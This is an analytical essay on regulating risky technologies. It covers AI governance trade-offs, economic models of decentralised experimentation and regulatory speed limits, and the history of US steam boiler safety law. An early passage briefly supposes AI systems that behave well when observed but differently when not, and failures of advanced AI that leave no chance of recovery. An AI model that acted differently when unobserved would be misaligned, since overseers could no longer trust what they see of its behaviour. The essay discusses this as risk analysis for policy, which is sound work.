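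Another reader noted that the hard part is deciding when to use the option. Winter and Bullock supported having governments write some of these decisions down in advance, as conditional rules that take effect if a specified event occurs. Such rules work if the event gives warning. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first unmistakable sign of danger could be a failure that leaves no time to act, and a government that had kept its options open would lose them all at once. The proposal fits Toner's goal much better if AI's failures start small and grow than if the first large one allows no recovery.

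### Facts and values

Whether people could recover from a failure of advanced AI is a factual question, but nobody can observe the decisive case beforehand, so any evidence until then is indirect. Yudkowsky and Soares's position would be weaker if the faults of weak systems kept predicting those of stronger ones, and if repairs kept working as capabilities grew. Evidence that systems behave well when observed but differently when not would support their position. How fast organisations adopt AI is also a factual question, and an easier one, because researchers can measure it each year.

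How bad concentrated power would be depends on facts as well as values. Past tyrants have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, a regime might never face such a refusal. Toner mentions the idea of AI-assisted "stable totalitarianism", which some safety researchers count as an existential risk. If such a regime could last indefinitely, concentrated power would itself be an irrecoverable failure, and people could no longer treat it as the cautious choice.

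The rest of the disagreement is about values, so it could persist even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that many developers with little central control would bring a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, while one controlled project would bring chances of 4 per cent and 20 per cent. Central control then removes 6 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 15 points of tyranny risk. Someone who accepts these figures should prefer central control only if they think permanent tyranny is less than two-fifths as bad as extinction (6 ÷ 15 = 0.4).

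## What formal models say about who should experiment and how fast

The last section ended with a comparison that took the chances of extinction and tyranny as given. Economists have built models in which the chances of success and failure depend on who may decide, what they can observe and who bears the losses. These models are far too simple to settle how a country should govern a technology, but they are useful because each conclusion rests on a few stated assumptions. Anyone who doubts one can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

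### Two kinds of error

People who judge new projects sometimes reject good ones and sometimes accept bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that how an organisation combines its members' judgments affects how often it makes each mistake, even if the members' skill stays the same. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each launch projects on their own authority, so if one rejects a project, another may still launch it.

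In a simple example, two screeners each approve a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and they make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, 0.8² = 64 per cent of good projects and 0.3² = 9 per cent of bad ones go ahead. If one approval is enough, a project stops only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent of good projects and 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of bad ones go ahead.

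The polyarchy lets through 32 percentage points more of the good projects and 42 points more of the bad. If good and bad projects are equally common, it does better only when the benefit of a good project is more than about 1.3 times the harm of a bad one (42 ÷ 32). If nine projects in ten are bad, the benefit has to be nearly twelve times the harm. Software start-ups can meet that test, because investors lose only what they put in and one success can repay many failures, but a project that might kill millions of people cannot. Wildavsky's complaint about trial without error still applies, because each extra approval required stops more good projects as well as more bad ones, and people mostly notice only the bad ones it stops.

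A committee can fall between the extremes. If three such screeners decide by majority vote, about 90 per cent of good projects and 22 per cent of bad ones pass. This is better than a single screener on both counts but takes more work. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weighed the gains from extra evaluation against its cost to find the best committee size and level of consensus. A society could therefore require one approval where failure would do little harm and near-unanimity where it would do a lot.

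All these figures depend on the screeners making independent mistakes. If they rely on the same faulty test, a second opinion adds almost nothing. The screeners also judge each project before anyone has tried it, but much of the case for decentralised experimentation concerns what other people learn after someone tries it.

### Parallel trials and free-riding

If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.5, one trial gives a 50 per cent chance, two give 75, three give 87.5 and four give about 94. Each further trial adds less than the one before, but everyone who can copy a success shares the benefit. If states serve as laboratories, as Brandeis suggested, the prospect of copying also tempts each one to free-ride on the others' experiments.

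Callander and Harstad (2015) model that temptation in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*. A district pays a cost *k* to experiment, and the experiment raises the value of its policy by 1 with probability *p*. Each district then sees all the results and may adopt its neighbour's policy.

Suppose two identical districts can each run an experiment that succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5 and costs *k* = 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. If its neighbour is already experimenting, its own experiment matters only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the district waits. It expects a payoff of 0.5 if it waits and 0.45 if it experiments. But the second experiment is worth 0.5 to the two districts together, because both would then use the successful policy. Their combined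 payoff is 0.9 with two experiments and 0.7 with one.

The problem gets worse with more districts. Among fifty such districts, the *n*th experiment has a combined value of 50 × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which exceeds its cost up to the seventh experiment, but districts deciding independently run only one. Copying can indeed take very little effort. Strumpf, in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), recounts that ten American states copied a California law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

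### Why districts choose experiments their neighbours cannot use

Real districts want different policies, so one that succeeds in a neighbouring district may suit them badly. In Callander and Harstad's model, each district has a favourite policy on a scale, such as one running from redistributive to market-based health reform, and is worse off the further its actual policy is from that favourite. Each district first chooses which policy to develop, then decides whether to pay for an experiment with it.

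If the districts are not too different, the best outcome for both requires them to develop policies somewhat closer together than their favourites, so that each can use the other's success. Self-interested districts may instead choose policies further apart than their favourites. A district that finds its neighbour's policy attractive will wait and copy it, so each district makes its own policy less attractive to the neighbour to make the neighbour experiment too.

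To illustrate with the earlier numbers, suppose a district's loss is the square of the distance between its policy and its favourite, and the two districts' favourites are 0.4 apart. A district's own experiment earns it 0.25 from the cases in which the neighbour fails, 0.05 less than the experiment costs. It can make up the difference only when both experiments succeed, because its own success then saves it from adopting a policy it likes less. This also happens with probability 0.25, so the district experiments only if its loss would be at least 0.2 greater under the neighbour's policy than under its own (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05).

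If both developed their favourite policies, the extra loss would be only 0.4² = 0.16, and one of them would wait. So each moves 0.05 further from its neighbour, past its own favourite, which raises the extra loss to 0.45² − 0.05² = 0.2. Both now experiment, but their policies are 0.5 apart, whereas the best arrangement would put them 0.2 apart.

### Harmonising after the experiments

Callander and Harstad next added a central government that does nothing until the experiments are over and then imposes one of the two policies on both districts. It chooses the policy that succeeded if only one did, and otherwise the one closer to what the median voter wants. Imposing one policy is wasteful at that point, because a district may have to give up a policy that works and suits it. But the prospect of it turns the experiments into a tournament, because a district without a successful experiment may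 have to adopt its neighbour's policy even when that policy has failed too.

The threat strengthens the incentive to experiment only if success is unlikely. If the neighbour will probably succeed, a district that also succeeds must still give up its policy half the time, so its success is worth less. The two effects cancel out at *p* = 0.5, and harmonising would not help the districts in the example above.

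Harmonising does help in an example from Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper, with *p* = 1/3, *k* = 1/4 and the same squared loss, if the districts' favourite policies are between 0.24 and 0.35 apart. With favourites 0.3 apart, for instance, the districts experiment with policies about 0.83 apart if they expect to remain independent and about 0.56 apart if they expect harmonisation.

With more districts, somebody else is more likely to succeed, and the tournament works less well. Harmonising can be better only if *p* is below 1/*n*. For fifty states, that means experiments with less than a 2 per cent chance of success, so the model is awkward to cite in support of federal preemption of state AI laws. However, the calculation gives no value to uniformity itself. When Callander and Harstad added a benefit from two districts having the same policy, centralisation was better once that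 benefit was large enough.

Another remedy is to pay the experimenter. In the example with two identical districts, suppose that a district must pay 0.1 to copy its neighbour's success. Running the second experiment still earns 0.25, plus 0.025 from the chance of selling a success and 0.025 from the chance of not having to buy one, for a total of 0.3, which equals the cost of the experiment. Callander and Harstad show that independent districts can reach the best possible outcome with a suitable payment, while harmonised districts never can.

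Their model also gives a reason for experimenters not to share everything. The more of a neighbour's success a district can copy, the more tempting it is to wait for the neighbour to experiment, so both districts can be better off if copying is imperfect. This supports something like a patent for successes, but gives no reason to let anyone conceal an accident.

### When central government experiments more

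Strumpf modelled a more powerful central government, which decides from the start whether to try a new policy but must use the same policy in every region. Because it counts what every region would learn, it has no reason to free-ride. Strumpf found that such a government experiments more than independent regions do if the regions are similar enough that they can learn from each other's results. The more regions there are, the less similar they need to be.

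This seems to contradict Callander and Harstad, whose model favours decentralisation when there are many districts, but Strumpf's central government orders the experiments, while the one in their model only chooses among the results. Strumpf also measured the amount of experimentation, which can be too high under a central government. His result may reverse when there are several new policies to try, because a region then learns more by testing a policy its neighbour is not testing. Free-riding can therefore encourage variety, while the central government tests one policy at a time.

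*Political Decentralization and Policy Experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2009) compares centralised and decentralised systems in a model where candidates for national office try to assemble a winning majority. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) cites it among papers suggesting that centralisation can produce more experimentation, and sometimes too much.

Wiseman and Owen's main historical case also casts doubt on Strumpf's assumption of uniformity. After huge dust storms and heavy losses of topsoil, the US Department of Agriculture built research stations in remote farming areas, tested ways of conserving soil and demonstrated them to farmers. A federal work programme then applied the methods around the country, varying them by region. Strumpf had reasons for his assumption, such as voters refusing to let their region have the least promising experiment. But a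 government may overcome these obstacles, and it can then vary its experiments while still valuing what everyone learns from them.

### When one failure harms everyone

In Callander and Harstad's model, a failed experiment costs the district that ran it some money but doesn't harm its neighbour. If twenty independent actors each ran one experiment with a 1 per cent chance of causing an irrecoverable failure for everybody, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

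Each extra trial also adds less to the chance that somebody succeeds, while the risk it adds barely falls. Suppose each trial has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success, but the seventh adds only about 0.8 points and still adds 0.9 to the chance of catastrophe. Six trials give a 98 per cent chance of success and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another fourteen would roughly triple the chance of catastrophe and barely raise the chance of success. Someone who considers catastrophe ten times as bad as success is good would stop after three trials.

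However, the 18 per cent comes from the number of trials, and one laboratory that ran all twenty would create the same risk. A monopoly is safer only if it runs fewer trials or takes more care. The figure also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 1 per cent reflects uncertainty about the technology itself, so that either everybody's version is deadly or nobody's is, then the total risk from twenty actors is still 1 per cent. Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere was of this kind, since the answer would have been the same for any country that tested a bomb.

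Actors can also differ in judgment rather than luck. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers several well-meaning actors who can each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing the genome of a dangerous virus. Each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and their estimates scatter around the truth. Any one of them can publish the genome, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even though nobody in it is reckless.

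Sah and Stiglitz call a group in which any member can act alone a polyarchy. If each of twenty actors independently has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Giving everyone a veto is too cautious, because twenty screeners who each independently pass a good project with probability 0.8 would all agree on only about 1 per cent of good projects.

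Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that actors give some weight to what the group as a whole would decide. They can pool their estimates or vote. An actor who cannot consult the others can still ask why none of them has acted, and treat their restraint as evidence against acting. This requires no central authority, but the actors must know that others face the same choice and must care about getting it right.

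An authority that could forbid the action would also restrain people who do not care, but it would then need some restraint itself. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models leaders who can exploit their members and who fear only that members will leave. In the simplest version, the leader and members split a fixed cost equally, so each departure raises the leader's share. If the cost is 100 and one member leaves, the leader pays 5 more in a group of five but only 0.04 more in a group of fifty. The threat of leaving therefore protects people much better in small groups than in large ones. Audits and legal penalties can protect people in large groups, and an authority set up to prevent a worldwide catastrophe would have to rely on such checks, because nobody could leave it.

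### Adopting a technology while learning about its dangers

Society can also limit a danger by going slowly while it learns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which many sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Sectors that can switch back then do so, but the others go on causing damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become.

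Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the initial probability is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is going to happen, it takes twenty years on average to arrive. Each sector should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds its expected yearly loss. That loss is the current yearly risk of disaster, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by everything the sector would then lose.

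They assumed that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and both start out equally good. Their condition for switching then gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Remaining probability of disaster | Sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
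|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should start slowly and speed up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. The third row shows, surprisingly, that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly if the potential damage exceeds the technology's benefits. Such a technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a delay of some years matters little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

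The figures of forty or sixty years depend on guesses, so the general shape of the path is more informative. Acemoglu and Lensman, for example, chose 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

Private firms would switch too early, because they count only the damage they would bear themselves. Sectors might also switch in the wrong order, since a social media platform can profit from disinformation that badly harms a democracy. A separate tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage its firms ignore, would correct both mistakes. A uniform tax delays every sector but cannot change the order in which they switch.

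Acemoglu and Lensman also examined a rule that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt the technology freely and makes all others wait until a set date. They called it a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means a scheme in which selected firms test products under supervision. They proved that some version of this rule always improves on leaving firms alone. To write it, the regulator must know roughly how much damage the technology could do in each sector.

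The model's argument for delay depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Nobody needs to go first, so the main benefit of experimenting disappears. Acemoglu and Lensman defended the assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and left experimentation to future work.

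Gans (2024) considered the opposite case, in which people learn about harms only by using the technology. That generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later reverse it. Gans also noted that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage innovation, citing Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

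### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Developers usually know more about their technology than regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that gives society the best worst-case result, whatever a developer might privately learn. They found that a tax on each further step of development can fail badly. A developer who sees no accident becomes slightly more confident at every step, just enough to make the next step worth the tax, while a regulator with the same evidence would stop. This is a realistic danger when harm would come all at once, as in a pandemic or a market crash. A fixed ceiling on development prevents this, and because the developer pays no tax on steps below the ceiling, they remain free to react to bad news.

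The developer in that model learns only by doing, which means finding out about a technology by scaling it up. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, which means letting time pass at a fixed scale. A drug company learns different things from treating more patients and from watching its first patients for ten years. Some side effects may appear only after many people have taken the drug for a long time. Scaling up risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits.

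For example, a firm can run a technology at a scale of 1 or 10 for two years, and can expand it but never shrink it. The technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case each unit of scale yields a benefit of 1 a year. If it is dangerous, each unit does harm of 5 a year. Running it at either scale for a year reveals whether it is safe.

Going straight to 10 is worth 2 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8 to society. Starting at 1, and expanding only if the technology proves safe, is worth 0.4 in the first year and 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 in the second, or 8.9 in total, so society should start small. But a firm that bears only a fifth of the harm expects 16 from going straight to 10 and 9.7 from starting small.

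Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information. It makes that path a ceiling for the firm, which may go more slowly without penalty. In the example, the ceiling is 1 in the first year and rises to 10 in the second if the technology proves safe.

They proved that no other rule gives society a better guarantee. Whatever the firm privately learns, however heavily it discounts harms, and however disproportionately it profits from success, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. In the example, a firm with no private information will go up to the ceiling, and society gets the expected 8.9. A firm that privately knows the technology is dangerous will not start, because it would lose money itself. The proof depends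 on the firm being biased towards more development, so that whenever the firm prefers to slow down, society benefits too. Under this rule, however, even a firm that knows the technology is safe must spend a year at a scale of 1, and society gets 11 when it could have had 20.

A firm that expects a regulator to change its rule may stall or rush to influence the new one. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can never replace the rest of it with something that is never worse and sometimes better. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. A regulator that uses it therefore does not have to bind itself in advance. The ceiling can move with new evidence, because the rule provides for that.

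To set the ceiling, the regulator must know how likely the technology is to be dangerous, how much good or harm it would do at each scale, and how much people would learn from another year or a further increase in scale. It does not need to know what the firm knows or exactly how biased the firm is. It must also be able to measure the scale and stop a firm from exceeding the ceiling.

Small errors in these estimates can change the regulator's decision. In the example, a regulator that thought the technology 91 per cent likely to be safe, instead of 90, would calculate that going straight to 10 was better and would set no effective limit. Disagreements about AI are much wider. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on catastrophic risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

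People can use a delay to learn how dangerous a technology is, and also to develop vaccines, safety techniques or laws that reduce the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe in this way and its harms are harder to remedy at larger scales. The regulator then has another reason to go slowly, but must also estimate how quickly the defences will arrive.

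Their model has only one firm. If several developers each stayed below their own ceiling, their combined scale could still exceed what the regulator considered safe. Each might also hold back in the hope of learning from the others' trials, as Callander and Harstad's districts do. A shared ceiling would limit total scale, but somebody would have to divide it among the developers. A speed limit is thus centralised regulation of the pace of development, even if it lets developers choose what to build and how to test it. It also does not bind developers outside the regulator's territory.

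## Steam boilers in the United States, 1816 to 1915

The models in the previous section mostly assume that people can tell whether an experiment failed and why. A steam boiler failure was obvious at once to everybody nearby, but engineers and scientists argued about the causes for half a century. During that time and the decades after, Americans started with almost no rules, then tried state laws, two federal acts, inspection by insurers and a common code written by engineers.

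In the best-known account, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John G. Burke argued that deaths on steamboats slowly wore down the belief that owners' self-interest would keep passengers safe, until Congress stepped in. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi checked that account against the growth of river traffic in a 1994 draft paper, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, and reached a more mixed conclusion.

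### Why boilers burst

A boiler bursts when the steam pressure inside exceeds what its metal can hold. The water is far above its normal boiling point, so when the shell opens, much of it turns to steam at once. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, notes that a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 pounds per square inch (psi) held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. Steamboats on the Mississippi and Ohio carried hundreds of gallons in each boiler, often directly below the passengers.

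The boilers on these western boats were vulnerable to low water. Hot gases from the fire passed through iron flues inside the boiler, and the flues stayed cool enough only while water covered them. That water was typically an inch deep, compared with about fourteen inches in a locomotive. The pump that refilled the boiler ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. If the water fell too far, the flues became red hot and gave way. Most explosions happened at or near docks.

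An explosion tended to destroy the boiler and kill the engineer watching it, so investigators had little evidence. Some people thought that hot iron split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others blamed electricity, or cold water flashing into steam when it touched red-hot metal. A magazine was still refuting the electrical theory in 1872, according to the online collection *Boiler Explosions*.

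### Learning on the rivers

Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly steamboat explosion to June 1816, on the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country. Estimates of deaths by 1848 range from about 2,200 to 3,270.

Traffic grew much faster than the number of explosions. Langlois and colleagues estimate that passengers and crew travelled about 180 million person-miles on the western rivers in 1831 and 2 billion in 1852. Explosions per mile fell for most of that time, with very little effective regulation.

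Much of the improvement came from craftsmen making small changes. By the late 1830s, western builders had settled on a simple high-pressure engine fed by a row of cylindrical boilers, so a repair that worked on one boat would probably work on another. Around 1850 they adopted glass water gauges, replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and fitted "doctor pumps", which kept feeding the boilers while the boat stood still. Engineers also investigated accidents themselves. After the *Edward Bates* exploded in 1848, a committee of the St. Louis engineers' association went aboard to look for the cause, and a Philadelphia journal printed its report (US Deadly Events, *1848 — Aug 12, Steamer Edward Bates boiler explosion, Miss. River*). These practices were close to what Polanyi meant by mutual adjustment.

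Decentralised adjustment worked less well for ideas than for hardware. Bernhardt tells of a boy in New Orleans who offered a pamphlet about boiler explosions to the engineer of the *Knoxville* in December 1850. The engineer replied that he understood his business, and the boat blew up the same day.

Owners also had too little reason to spend money on safety. They lost the boat in an explosion but usually paid nothing for the passengers killed, because few families sued and most owners had too little money to be worth suing. Good safety devices could cost $150. Engineers sometimes served an apprenticeship of only three months, and an owner who paid for longer training could lose the engineer to a competitor. Passengers could not judge whether a boiler was safe, and some urged captains to race. A document on steamboat safety printed by the U.S. Congress describes "the futility of relying alone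 on the self-interest of proprietors" and adds that engineers became so used to danger that they stopped noticing it.

Engineers sometimes disabled safety valves partly for safety. Bernhardt explains that an engineer might need a burst of extra pressure to keep a boat off the rocks in a strong current, and that many more people had drowned in such circumstances than boilers had killed. A rule that only limited pressure would therefore have exposed passengers to a different danger.

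### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate boiler accidents. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, had just begun its own inquiry. It had used up its donors' goodwill on an expensive study of water power and planned only to send out questionnaires. Ingham offered to pay for experiments, at an estimated cost of $1,500. Historians generally regard this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

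A team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache built a small glass boiler with brass ends, so they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They found no sign that water broke down into explosive gas. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, the opposite of what the flash theory predicted. Many western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, so the team took some to a quarry and raised the pressure slowly until the boilers exploded. Another group measured how much strength iron and copper lost when heated.

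The Franklin Institute published its first report in 1836. The results were useful to every boat owner in the country, but no single owner would have paid for them. Districts in Callander and Harstad's model similarly prefer copying an experiment to running one. But $1,500 was not a large sum for an industry of that size, so organising the payment was a bigger obstacle than affording it.

The experiments had cost little and answered the main questions, but for more than a decade hardly anybody running engines on the rivers had read the findings. According to Langlois and colleagues, the Institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the federal Commissioner of Patents issued long extracts from it in a print run of 10,000.

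### The acts of 1838 and 1852

Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several western states followed. Their laws had little effect because boats crossed state lines constantly. A boat on the lower Mississippi could pass through ten states, so a strict state could not protect its citizens from a careless owner based elsewhere. Congress had the power to regulate the whole river system but did not use it until the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people.

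Under the resulting act, federal judges appointed the inspectors, but the inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. Congress gave them no criteria for judging a boiler and did not require them to test one under pressure. It also told courts to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. This might have made owners pay damages, but few people sued under the new rule either.

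The U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers in August 1852. The new act had these main provisions:

- Before a boiler went into use, and every year afterwards, inspectors had to fill it with water and pump up the pressure. For a standard new high-pressure boiler they tested at 165 psi and allowed a working pressure of 110.
- Inspectors received government salaries, and lost their posts if they took any other payment. Owners paid a yearly fee to the customs office, whatever the inspectors decided.
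- Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. They also had to report defects and serious accidents.
- Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to agree on common rules. They also collected evidence on the causes of explosions, so that the Treasury could recommend changes to the law.

Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for mileage and risk on the western rivers give the following totals for boiler explosions:

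| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 |
| 1839–44 | 48 | 366 | 10 | 76 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 9 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

In the eight years after the 1852 act, about half as many people died as in the eight years before it, although traffic was 1.7 times as heavy. The risk of death per mile fell by more than 70 per cent.

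Langlois and colleagues then estimated how much of this would have happened without the act. They estimated the trend before the act, allowing for the boats' age and crowding, and projected it forward. The projection implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were 47. An explosion killed about twelve people on average, so if the act caused the whole difference, it saved roughly a thousand lives. The gap narrowed over time, and by 1860 the projected rate was less than twice the actual one. This suggests that much of the act's effect was to bring forward improvements that the owners would have made eventually.

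New pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, so the 1852 act may not deserve all the credit. But the three economists found no similar break when they looked for one in 1848 or 1850. They also found no effect from the 1838 act. That result is less convincing, because the explosion rate halved around 1838, and with only 36 yearly figures it is difficult to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep trend. They also describe a system that was steadily becoming safer before 1852. Explosions did become less frequent, but the death rate was higher in 1845–52 than in 1839–44, because each explosion killed more people as boats grew larger and more crowded.

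The act's first results overstated how well it worked. In an 1853 letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, one of the act's promoters wrote that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the act took effect. Boiler explosions on the western rivers killed 10 people in 1853 and 114 in 1854.

### A rule that came too early, and one that came too late

The act also required a fusible alloy on the boiler flues, meant to melt and let the steam escape if the boiler became too hot. France already had such a rule, but the Franklin Institute had found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy and change its melting point. Bache had suggested enclosing the alloy in a tube. Congress made the alloy compulsory before anyone could reliably produce it. More than a year after the act took effect, Treasury secretary Guthrie was still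 asking a chemist to prepare some for tests (*Letter from James B. Guthrie to James Curtis Booth, February 7, 1854*).

The Treasury backed one device that used the alloy, the Evans safety guard. Its inventor had written the pamphlet that the *Knoxville*'s engineer turned down. By 1855 hundreds of boats carried the device. Bernhardt found that it apparently worked badly, and that engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery to it. Their resistance drove it off the boats by the early 1860s. The Treasury had chosen one solution for every boat before enough people had tried it, and the mistake took most of a decade to undo. Hayek and Wildavsky would have expected this kind of mistake from a central authority.

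The pressure test depended much less on knowing why boilers burst. A boiler that could not hold cold water at 165 psi should not be used for steam at 110 psi, whether or not hydrogen caused explosions. Cold water also releases little energy when a boiler fails, so inspectors could find a weak boiler without blowing it up. In 1817 a committee in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and adding a second safety valve locked against tampering, but the state legislature ignored it. Congress could have required both about thirty years before it did. Even then, enforcement was weak. Bernhardt found that boats often ran at 175 to 200 psi and that inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170 psi, which was still above the standard test pressure.

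Other early proposals would have done harm. In 1824 members of the House discussed banning high-pressure boilers, which would have outlawed the cheap, light engine that western river transport came to depend on. Langlois and colleagues point out that up to 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people than high-pressure ones. The details that Congress got right in 1852 came mostly from existing practice. Western builders were already making its standard boiler, which was 42 inches across with iron a quarter of an inch thick.

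### Inspection by insurers

The 1852 act did not apply to factories, and it did not end disasters on passenger boats. In April 1865 the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. Design World attributes the explosion partly to low water in the boilers, which splashed against overheated metal as the boat swayed.

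The next year a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. In the 1850s some of them had belonged to a local club that discussed boiler explosions and concluded that these had ordinary causes, which regular inspection could find. The company insured a boiler only if its own inspectors could examine it, and it spent much of its premium income on inspections. Under this arrangement, which present-day proposals for private inspection of AI resemble, the company that paid for an explosion also knew how to prevent one. Its inspectors also spread knowledge between factories that had no other contact, because an inspector who found a faulty valve in one mill knew to look for the same fault in the next. From 1867 the company published a magazine with lists of explosions and their likely causes.

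By the start of 1888, according to the boiler maker's handbook *Steam*, Hartford had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, or nearly two for every three boilers. Many defects would never have caused an explosion, so the figures do not measure how many lives the inspections saved. But so many defects make it hard to believe that owners left to themselves were keeping their boilers in good order.

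Insurance was voluntary, and the owners who bought it were probably more careful than the rest. It also covered only the costs that owners had to pay. An employer owed an injured worker nothing unless the worker won a lawsuit, and courts gave employers strong defences until states began to pass workers' compensation laws around 1910. Insurers therefore had good reason to protect factory buildings but much less reason to protect the people inside them. In 1897 Hartford recorded 365 boiler explosions in the United States.

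Manufacturers also reduced the damage from boiler failures through better design, without being ordered to. In a water-tube boiler, the water runs through many narrow tubes instead of filling one large drum. An engineer quoted in the handbook *Steam* explained that such boilers held about as much energy as others, but that a break would probably release only a small part of it. The handbook's publisher sold boilers and so had an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound.

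### From Brockton to a common code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through the roof. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The boiler had a lap seam, in which the edge of one plate overlaps the edge of the next. The overlap makes the shell slightly out of round, so the metal beside the rivets bends a little whenever the pressure rises and falls. After years of use the metal can crack under the overlap, where an inspector cannot see.

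Another shoe factory exploded in Lynn the following year, and in 1907 Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules. The state's chief inspector headed the board, and its other members represented boiler makers, users, insurers and operating engineers. The board wrote the first detailed state code for building stationary boilers. The state accepted inspections by insurance companies it had authorised, rather than replacing them.

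Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911, but other states and cities wrote their own, with different formulas for the strength of a plate or joint. The same boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next, so manufacturers had to build different versions, and an owner who moved a boiler across a state line might have to scrap it. Some variety is useful while people are still finding out which rules work, but much of this variety did not help them find out, because no state compared its formula with its neighbour's.

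In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose president was a boiler manufacturer, appointed a committee to write a common code. Its chairman, John A. Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The committee circulated a draft, received many objections, and held hearings in 1914. The society approved the final version early in 1915. The code required larger boilers to have butt joints, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps and the shell stays round. It also required a shell's calculated bursting pressure to be at least five times its working pressure.

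The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it, and many did over the following years. This was late harmonisation of the kind that Callander and Harstad modelled, though there is little sign that states wrote their own codes hoping they would be imposed on other states. The society kept its committee to answer questions and revise the rules, so an engineer who found a fault in the code did not need every state legislature to correct it.

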